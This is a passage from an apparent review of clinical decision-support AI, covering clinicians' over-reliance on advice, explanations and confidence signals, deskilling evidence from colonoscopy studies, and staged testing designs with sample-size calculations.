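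Results for explanations are inconsistent across the studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues. Of the thirteen that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with the same kind of AI without explanations. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and in one of those three, clinicians also accepted more correct advice. The six null results do not prove that explanations have no effect, because this count gives small studies the same weight as large ones.

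Some of the favourable results are also weak evidence about over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was right, so someone who always accepted it would have got a perfect score. The benefit of the AI's answer can also be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the pixels behind the prediction. The gain from adding the highlighting was not statistically significant.

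### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinician who commits to a judgement first can compare the advice with it. She should also make fewer errors of omission, because she finishes her own search before the aid can narrow it.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of forcing people to deliberate. Lay people online chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In some versions they had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in others they had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Busy clinicians may well look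 for ways around a design they find annoying.

The study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues is more informative about both correct and incorrect advice. On clear-cut findings, committing to a judgment before seeing the software's advice raised accuracy by four points when the software was wrong and lowered it by two when it was right. If those differences are real, committing first lowers overall accuracy with any software that is right more than two thirds of the time, as almost any aid worth buying would be. In their review, Jackson and colleagues found only one study that tested the order of advice and judgment, and performance was also higher there when clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before judging the patient.

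The largest comparison of the two orders for LLM advice is the GPT-4 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 27 physicians saw the model's answer first and 43 answered first. The two groups' overall scores did not clearly differ. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth four points per case, rose in 52 cases after physicians read the model's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13.

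Gaining eight points for each one lost is a good result, but the ratio depends on the quality of the advice. The model was seldom wrong, so physicians had few opportunities to be misled. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at each case a second time, after already spending several minutes on it. This can't be ruled out, because no group reconsidered its answers without the model.

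Having the physician answer first also has a drawback with an LLM that it doesn't have with image software, because the model's analysis tends to follow the answer the physician has pasted in. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had answered first. The 3% is surprisingly low, since those physicians could see the model's list when they wrote their own. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

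One technical solution is for the software to analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer, store the result, and reveal it once she has committed to an answer. She then benefits from thinking the case through first and still gets an independent opinion.

Physicians who answered first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant after Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians, all from the group that answered first, who had not fully followed the procedure. More physicians are likely to depart from the steps on a busy shift, given that one in seven did so during a paid hour with a facilitator present.

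### Signals of when the aid may be wrong

A reliability signal is an estimate, shown with each piece of advice, of how likely that advice is to be right. In principle this is the most selective remedy, because clinicians can check doubtful advice carefully and accept the rest.

The best test with physicians is the second trial by Qazi's group, the 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six test cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, and saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each accuracy rating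 was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over sound and flawed recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, they scored about 15 points higher on those. But physicians may also have accepted more of the sound advice because of a green light, and we can't tell from the combined score how much of the gain came from each. We also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

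The result is encouraging because the signals improved accuracy overall, even if they led physicians to reject some correct advice. However, the test was fairly easy, since another LLM should detect a serious error that a researcher has written into a sound recommendation. ChatGPT's own mistakes may be harder for other LLMs to detect, because they have learned from much of the same text and may share its misconceptions.

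A light that turns red when a recommendation may be wrong and green otherwise is also a decision aid, and physicians can rely on it too much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a physician without the light catches half of them and misses 50. With the light, she stops checking the green recommendations and checks the red ones thoroughly enough to catch every error. If the light turns red for 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, she misses only 20. If it turns red for only 40, she misses 60, which is 10 more than she missed without it.

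Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, measured what people do when a signal is misleading. The 272 participants were American adults recruited online. They read basic facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The other four saw a prediction from an AI that was right 80% of the time, with or without further information:

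- the prediction alone;
- the prediction and the AI's overall accuracy;
- the prediction and the AI's confidence in it;
- the prediction, the overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for similar people.

Each participant judged 40 people and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The AI was wrong about eight of them. The researchers chose these eight so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were appropriately below 80% for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four.

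People working alone were right 78.0% of the time, and those who saw only the AI's prediction were right 79.0% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's overall accuracy reached 79.6%, which was not significantly better than working alone. Participants who saw the AI's confidence reached 82.5%, and those who saw its accuracy for similar people reached 81.5%. The last two groups did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its errors without rejecting too much of its good advice.

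The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that participants followed the AI, compared with those who saw only the prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Information added | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

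Showing the AI's overall accuracy raised compliance by about the same amount whether its prediction was right or wrong, though the increase for wrong predictions could be due to chance. With either of the two case-specific signals, participants followed right predictions more often, and they followed wrong ones less often when the signal was low. When the signal was high for a wrong prediction, they followed it more often than they would have with no signal. Someone who would have accepted 80% of such predictions would accept about 92% when shown a high confidence score.

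*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article from the same group, uses these results to recommend that medical aids show their performance on similar past cases. The published odds show that when the AI was wrong but confident, this signal made participants more likely to follow the error, although the article describes it as especially valuable in those cases. The signal may have done less harm than a confidence score, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Telling a doctor how the aid performed on similar patients is still sensible, because she can understand such a figure without knowing how the software works. But the evidence that it works better than a confidence score is weak, and it comes from a task in which people guessed incomes.

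Clinicians seem to react to high confidence in the same way. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested displays of certainty in medicine. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when it showed high certainty. The other was the chest X-ray experiment with boxes and typical X-rays. The researchers assigned its confidence levels at random, so the levels could not help physicians recognise wrong advice.

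The harm depends on how often the aid is confidently wrong. Behzad and colleagues designed their study so that half of the aid's errors were high-confidence. A well-calibrated aid is right in about 95% of the cases it rates at 95% confidence, so its high-confidence errors are rare. But calibration can fail when the aid is used on a different patient population. The biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues show how software can learn a shortcut such as age, and a model that treats age as a sign of pneumonia may give wrong answers with high confidence. A signal derived from the model's own output therefore protects least against the systematic faults that clinicians also find hardest to see.

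### Remedies in patient care

None of these trials of explanations, order or reliability signals involved patients under treatment. The same is true of nearly all the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Twenty-six were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and only two took place in real clinics. Twelve used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled. Only one study followed clinicians' use of an aid over time, for two weeks.

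Hospitals and screening programmes have nevertheless used some of these remedies for years. Radiologists using older mammography software were instructed to read the images first, but nothing enforced this. The software in the German PRAIM study did enforce it for safety-net alerts, which appeared only after the radiologist's reading. Radiologists found cancers after these alerts, which shows that advice given after a judgement can correct errors in real care. However, PRAIM did not compare these alerts with alerts shown from the start, and its software showed "normal" tags before the reading, which is what having radiologists commit to a judgement first is meant to avoid.

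At Penda, officers left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and individual feedback, but this mainly addressed under-reliance. In the later trial at the same clinics, officers still at least partly followed most of the advice that reviewers judged unsafe or inappropriate. Hospitals can also make alerts more believable by removing false ones, which requires nothing more of clinicians.

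## Clinicians' skills after long use of an aid

Experiments on reliance usually last an hour or two, but a clinician may use the same aid for years, long enough for her ability to work without it to change. Deskilling is the loss of that ability after prolonged use of an aid. Automation bias, by contrast, affects one decision at a time and stops when the aid is off. A trainee who has always worked with an aid may never have learned to work without one.

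Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes those she finds. The aids draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which an aid raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly by helping endoscopists find adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

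The detection rates below are invented, and belong to three endoscopists who have each used an aid for a year.

| Endoscopist | Unaided, at the start | With the aid, after a year | Unaided, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the aid but keeps her skill | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Loses skill | 30% | 34% | 24% |
| Trainee who does not acquire the skill | 15% | 34% | 18% |

All three reach 34% with the aid, so a hospital that records only aided examinations cannot tell them apart. The trainee's problem is the hardest to detect because her unaided rate has risen slightly. It shows only in a comparison with similar trainees who learned without the aid and have reached, say, 28%.

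### Four Polish centres before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, the centres introduced ENDO-AID, a polyp detector made by Olympus, as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on.

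The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the about three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
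| Adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), equivalent to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about the same (0.062 and 0.063 per examination).

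Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decrease pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their December 2025 reply to several letters about the study, they were more cautious and described it as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Objections to the Polish study

Nobody randomised the endoscopists to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Because the first 100 examinations at each centre did not count, most of the second period probably fell after the suspension. The periods before and after AI was introduced are therefore nearly the same as those before and after the suspension.

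Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on statistical adjustment. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more often male, which raises it. The drop remained after they adjusted for both. But they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. It is also unclear whether the endoscopists were busier, because the examination count leaves out the screening examinations they had stopped doing.

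The examinations with AI offer a rough check on whether endoscopists had lost skill. Another trial of the same software found a relative increase in detection of about 20%, so endoscopists who had kept their skill and saw similar patients should have reached about 34% with it, but the rate was 25.3%. Either the software made up for only part of a large loss of skill, or these patients had fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI. Within the second period, the rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a relative difference of 13%, which is not far from the expected 20%.

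Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same rates. If alternating between aided and unaided work makes endoscopists less careful without the aid, randomised trials have compared AI with unusually poor unaided work and overstated its benefit. The stable number of advanced adenomas fits this explanation slightly better than a difference in patients. Careless endoscopists mostly overlook small growths, whereas patients with fewer adenomas should also have fewer advanced ones. However, a proportional fall in advanced adenomas, to about 0.049 per examination, would be well within the margin of error.

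Another weakness is the small number of endoscopists. If they had kept their earlier detection rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period. Five women, who did 27% of the examinations in that period, account for about 26 of those 40. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, the tendency for ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. That could explain why detection fell most at those two centres, but it less naturally explains why it fell at all four.

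The researchers reply that a short study period leaves less time for unrelated changes, and that the skills of such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to shift much in a few months. The second point weakens their case, because if three months is too short for veterans to lose skill for other reasons, it is probably too short for AI to erode it. A change in attention is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that endoscopists may become less motivated and less focused when the software is off. Endoscopists who were paying less attention could recover as soon as they tried harder.

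Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that clinicians practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and redirect their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each video frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. The Polish data do not include how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they cannot be used to test this. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when an aid was running. This shows reliance during the examination, but it is not known whether the habit persists with the aid off.

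### Later studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without an aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

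| Endoscopists | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the inexperienced group while it was on. Their raw detection rate was still higher after its removal, mainly because the three endoscopists who had found polyps least often at the start did 44% of the group's examinations in the first phase but only 12% in the last. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the inexperienced group and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced group. Neither figure is adjusted for differences between patients. The inexperienced group's patients were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences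 are associated with higher detection, so they could hide a small loss of skill.

The Norwegian result does not rule out the Polish one. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall among experienced endoscopists from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the drop in Poland. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive endoscopist would be most likely to miss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the studies. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may exist only during exposure and fade afterwards. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one centre (53, according to a 2026 author commentary) for three years, with an aid in half of the examination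 rooms. They alternated between aided and unaided work, as the Polish endoscopists did.

The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the aid to 2,356 examined without it and kept a running total of results to track changes in performance. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before using the aid improved even in unaided examinations. The others showed no significant change. But all the endoscopists gained three years of experience, and no group worked entirely without the aid, so the aid may not have contributed to the improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, finds it reassuring but notes that the investigators included developers of the software.

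Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, object that endoscopists in the Japanese study found more high-grade adenomas and cancers without the aid. They suspect that its boxes draw attention to trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives percentages for high-grade adenomas of 4.6% without the aid and 3.0% with it, but the counts are close, at 79 and 72. The percentages appear to be shares of all adenomas found, and the aid added many small ones to that total. The gap in cancers, 31 without the aid and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. But those cancers averaged 2 cm across, and endoscopists seldom overlook something that size, so the patients may have differed in ways the matching did not account for.

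### Can an aid teach?

An aid could also teach novices by repeatedly pointing out growths they have overlooked. Evidence of this learning has to come from examinations they perform with the aid off. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with an aid had an adenoma detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without one, but they were using the aid when this was measured, so the result doesn't show whether they learned from it.

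*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Poland who had trained with an aid and three who had trained without one, using the first 1,000 unaided examinations each performed after training. The group trained with the aid found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the other group in 30.3%. For sessile lesions, which are flat and easily missed, the rates were 12.5% and 7.1%.

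The reported confidence interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as independent, but the comparison is between two groups of three trainees. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in earlier research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite. If the standard deviation is five points, two groups of three will differ by five points or more about one time in five, even if training with an aid has no effect. The researchers also used existing records rather than assigning trainees to a type of training.

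Outside colonoscopy, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026) tested software that showed an expert's movements to people learning to stitch kidney wounds on a training model with a surgical robot. Those who had trained with the guidance still outperformed the control group in sessions without it, and they did better on six key measures at the final assessment. Showing learners how to move may teach them more than marking polyps they were supposed to find, because they still have to make the movements themselves.

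The opposite concern is that trainees who always see the answer never learn to find it themselves. *Deskilling dilemma*, a commentary, argues that learners may perform well with familiar prompts and badly when the prompts are missing or misleading. This is plausible but largely untested in medicine. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The Norwegian study of endoscopists is also inconclusive on this question. Its inexperienced group gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases without clearly improving. The aid might have interfered with normal learning, or they might have stopped improving by then anyway.

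### A trial that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with the aid and another without it. An endoscopist who loses skill in the first period would carry that loss into the second, so a better design would randomise endoscopists to regular use or no use for at least a year, with trainees and experienced endoscopists randomised separately.

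Both groups would work without the aid for a few weeks before the trial and again every three months, seeing patients assigned to them at random. Any change in the patients or the workload, such as the Polish suspension, would then affect both groups. At the end, the first group would stop using the aid for some months to show whether any loss of skill reverses.

The trial would need many endoscopists. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% with 80% power would take about 810 unaided examinations per group if all examinations were independent. But examinations by the same endoscopist are correlated, because some endoscopists find more adenomas than others. If true detection rates vary between endoscopists with a standard deviation of six percentage points and each endoscopist contributes 100 unaided examinations, the trial needs about 2,400 examinations and 24 endoscopists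 per group. Measuring each endoscopist's detection rate at the start would reduce these numbers somewhat.

Endoscopists should also look for polyps in a fixed set of recorded examinations, knowing it is a test. If an endoscopist finds fewer adenomas in ordinary unaided work but does as well as before on the recordings, she has probably become less attentive. If she does worse on both, she has probably lost skill. The recordings cannot replace real examinations because they do not test how well she handles the camera.

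### Outages and the aid's own errors

Lapsed attention and lost skill need different remedies. A reminder might restore attention, but rebuilding skill takes practice, which a hospital cannot provide on the day its software fails.

An aid can hide a clinician's loss of skill until an outage. Suppose a clinician is right for 80% of patients unaided and uses an aid that is right for 90%. She accepts 70% of its corrections and 20% of its misleading advice. By the formula for assisted accuracy, she is right for about 91% of patients with the aid. If her unaided accuracy falls to 70%, her accuracy with the aid falls only to 87.5%, but during an outage she makes 30 errors per 100 patients instead of 20.

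The clinician may also become worse at recognising the aid's errors, since that takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. If she accepts the aid's misleading advice as often as its corrections, her accuracy with the aid falls to 84%. She may not notice the decline, because clinicians often learn little even from the outcomes they see, and an endoscopist seldom hears about a polyp she missed.

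In colonoscopy, unaided skill matters even when the software works perfectly, because the software can only mark what the camera shows. It cannot find a polyp behind a fold that the endoscopist has not exposed. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that current aids do not warn endoscopists when they have inspected too little of the bowel wall or withdrawn the camera too quickly.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the aid off, in routine work or simulation, and separate checks of aided and unaided performance. Levartovsky and Kopylov want similar sessions for trainees. If the aid does increase adenoma detection, patients examined without it during practice miss that benefit. Simulation avoids this problem, but a trainee who has never worked unaided will eventually have to examine real patients without the aid, preferably with a supervisor watching the same screen.

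## Testing a tool before release

Deskilling takes months or years to appear, so no test can rule it out before a decision aid goes into use. Developers and hospitals can look for most of the other problems beforehand with a series of tests, each more realistic and usually more expensive than the last.

| Test | Who sees the output | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
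| Accuracy on local records | Researchers | How often the aid would have been right about the hospital's past patients | Whether it works on live data |
| Silent trial | Researchers | Accuracy on live data, and the number and timing of alerts | What clinicians do with the output |
| Reader study | Clinicians, on test cases | How right and wrong advice change their judgement | Whether they act the same way at work |
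| Small supervised launch | A few clinicians, in patient care | Whether the aid fits into their work and whether they use it | Whether patients benefit |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians in one arm, in patient care | The aid's effect on care or on patients' health | Rare harms, and effects at other hospitals |

An aid can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Expert reviewers approved nearly all the sampled outputs from SHAKED, the LLM system for emergency physicians, but physicians used it less and less. The American kidney-injury alerts changed what clinicians ordered without measurably helping patients.

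### Local records and live data

A developer's accuracy figures come from other hospitals' patients, and accuracy can vary a lot between hospitals, as it did for the first Epic sepsis model. To estimate a tool's sensitivity on its own patients to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs records from about 100 patients with the disease. If 2% of its patients have the disease, it needs about 5,000 records in total.

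Old records can also make an aid look better than it is. They may contain test results that arrived after the aid would have had to give its warning, or a treatment order showing that the doctor already suspected the disease. In a silent trial, the software runs on live patient data while clinicians can't see its output, so it can use only what is in the record at that moment. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary introducing an international project on silent trials, adds that hospitals can use these trials to choose cut-offs and check that the software fits into their systems.

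Accuracy can fall sharply in a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. The model performed well again once the researchers corrected for these changes. They counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, which depends partly on the family's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. A silent trial that checks predictions against decisions made in routine care may therefore count a disagreement with the surgeon as an error by the software.

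A silent trial is also a good time to check the aid's inputs. The QRISK2 fault in England occurred in the transfer of diagnoses from the patient's record to the calculator. If staff enter the data for 100 patients by hand and compare the resulting scores with the automatic ones, they have an 87% chance of finding a fault that changes the score of one patient in 50.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that silent trials, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, have received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. McCradden, who leads the project behind the review, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Mandatory silent trials would catch many technical faults, but they would not show whether clinicians rely too much on a tool.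 Older mammography software marked most cancers, yet it did not help radiologists find more of them in practice.

### A reader study that can detect over-reliance

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the aid. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to include enough cases in which the aid is wrong and report the results for those cases separately, since an overall average can hide a drop in accuracy on them.

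The wrong advice should be errors the aid made in the silent trial, rather than invented ones. Clinicians also have to judge these cases without the aid, so researchers can tell how many of the clinicians' errors the advice caused.

The number of different cases matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose the share of readers misled by wrong advice varies between cases with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With only three such cases, as in the Swedish eardrum study, the average has a standard error of about 14 points, even with hundreds of readers. With 40 such cases, the standard error falls to about four points.

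The study should recruit clinicians who will use the aid, including the least experienced. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch's team, inexperienced radiologists did far worse than very experienced ones after wrong suggestions, so a study that recruited only senior radiologists would have missed much of the problem. Each participant should judge every case twice, once with the aid and once without it, some weeks apart. Half should start with the aid and half without it, to prevent practice and memory from favouring one condition. If clinicians will see the aid's output from the start of each case in practice, participants should see it then too.

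Clinicians testing a tool should also work at their normal pace. According to AHRQ, the American healthcare research agency, people are particularly likely to over-rely on automation when they have little time or a heavy workload. A radiologist with only one case to read may check advice that she would accept at the end of a long list. Researchers can give her as many cases as she usually reads and the usual amount of time to finish them.

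### Realistic error rates and enough errors

The disease should also be as common in the study as it is in practice, and the aid should be wrong as often. But then there will be very few missed cases to analyse. If a disease affects 1% of patients and an aid detects 90% of cases, it will miss only ten cases among 10,000 patients.

Clinicians won't read 10,000 test cases so that researchers can study ten rare ones. Researchers therefore usually include extra rare cases, then weight the results by how common each type of case is in practice. The table gives invented results for a study with 200 cases.

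| Type of case | Cases in the study | Patients per 10,000 in practice | Readers right without the aid | Readers right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, and the aid flags it | 40 | 90 | 80% | 90% |
| Disease, and the aid misses it | 40 | 10 | 60% | 40% |
| No disease, and no flag | 80 | 9,405 | 92% | 95% |
| No disease, but the aid flags it | 40 | 495 | 85% | 65% |

In the study, readers detect 70% of disease cases without the aid and 65% with it, because the aid misses half of the cases. In practice it would miss only a tenth, so the same results imply that readers would detect 78% without it and 85% with it. Readers in the study also wrongly suspect disease in 10% of healthy patients without the aid and 15% with it, but in practice the aid would lower this rate from 8.4% to 6.5%.

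The weighting assumes that readers treat wrong advice the same way whether it is rare or common. This is doubtful, since AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails.

Researchers can deal with this by calculating the worst case. If readers overlooked every case of disease that the aid missed, they would still detect 81% of cases, compared with 78% without the aid. But if they accepted every false flag, they would suspect disease in 9.8% of healthy patients, compared with 8.4% without the aid. In this example, the researchers can be fairly confident that the aid improves detection, but they need to know more about how readers respond to rare false flags.

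Testers could check whether the main group's results reflect practice by giving a separate group of readers some of the same wrongly flagged cases, mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones and spread over several weeks. If the second group accepts more of the false flags, its results are the better guide to practice. Disease should also be rare in the second group's cases, because people search less thoroughly when they seldom find anything.

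### A small supervised launch

Clinicians who read cases in a study know that no patient depends on their answers, and they receive the information they need already collected. In a small supervised launch, a few clinicians use the aid with real patients for some weeks, while a senior colleague reviews their decisions soon enough to correct any dangerous ones.

Penda's managers discovered AI Consult's delays and the officers' late note-writing by watching the officers work. A reader study would not have shown either problem. A launch also shows whether clinicians keep using the aid once it is no longer new.

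A launch includes too few patients to show that an aid is safe. If none of 300 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of patients. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the safety board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. Even if none of them had suffered a serious harm, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 330.

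Supervision also changes the results, because clinicians may take more care when they know a colleague will review their decisions. Those who volunteer for a launch are often the most interested in the software. Without a control group, an improvement on the previous month is weak evidence that the tool helps, as the Chinese trial of a kidney-disease aid showed.

### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

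A randomised trial provides the missing comparison. The simplest design randomly assigns each patient to care with or without the aid. The same clinician may then treat patients in both arms, as in the American kidney-injury trial, and apply what she learns from the aid to patients assigned to care without it. This contamination makes the aid's effect look smaller than it is.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers because an officer couldn't realistically switch between working with the LLM and working as if she had never seen its advice. Some contamination was still possible because officers in the two arms worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. The researchers also had to exclude 306 patients who had seen officers from both arms.

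Randomising whole clinics or hospitals prevents most of this. But sites differ in their patients and staff, and a trial usually includes few of them. If Penda's 16 clinics had been randomly split into two groups of eight, one group could easily have ended up with most of the clinics that had sicker patients.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the aid, and the sites switch to it in random order until all have it. This design suits a hospital network that intends to adopt the aid everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. It also lets researchers compare each site before and after the switch.

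The design's weakness is that most of the data with the aid come from later months. Suppose four groups of clinics start using the aid one after another over five periods, and treatment failures fall steadily from 2.4% to 1.6% for unrelated reasons. Even if the aid does nothing, failures will average 2.2% without it and 1.8% with it. Researchers therefore have to compare clinics with and without the aid in the same period.

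All four centres in the Polish colonoscopy study adopted AI shortly before Poland suspended its screening programme, which made the effects of the two changes hard to separate. A stepped introduction, with centres starting several months apart, would have made this easier, because the suspension would have affected some centres before they had AI and others afterwards.

### How many patients a trial needs

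Suppose a trial aims to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. The number of patients needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, the formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm.

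This is enough only if patients' outcomes are independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so when a trial randomises clinicians, each additional patient per clinician adds less information. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. If each clinician treats m patients, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients. With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of 0.01, this factor is 1.89, and the trial needs about 20,400 patients and 227 clinicians per arm.

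The Kenyan trial needed only 103 clinicians in total because its planners aimed to detect only a large effect, a halving of failures. They also assumed a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006.

Following more patients per clinician reduces the number of clinicians a trial needs, but with diminishing returns. If each clinician treated 400 patients instead of 90, the trial would need about 135 clinicians per arm instead of 227, but 54,000 patients per arm instead of 20,400. With a ρ of 0.01, it would need at least 108 clinicians per arm however many patients each one treated.

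Randomising individual patients would avoid this increase but allow more contamination. If patients in the control arm received a fifth of the aid's benefit through what their clinicians had learned, their failure rate would be 1.9% instead of 2.0%, and the trial would need about 16,400 patients per arm, still fewer than 20,400. Randomising patients would require the larger trial only if the control arm received nearly 30% of the benefit. But even if it received only a fifth, the trial would measure a benefit of 0.4 percentage points when the real one is 0.5, and adding patients doesn't correct that error.

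### When patient outcomes are too rare

Hospital admissions and deaths matter more than treatment failures but are even rarer in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues considered extending their trial to study them but decided against it because simulations suggested they would need more than 100,000 patients. They consider it an open question which outcome is best for testing a general-purpose aid in primary care.

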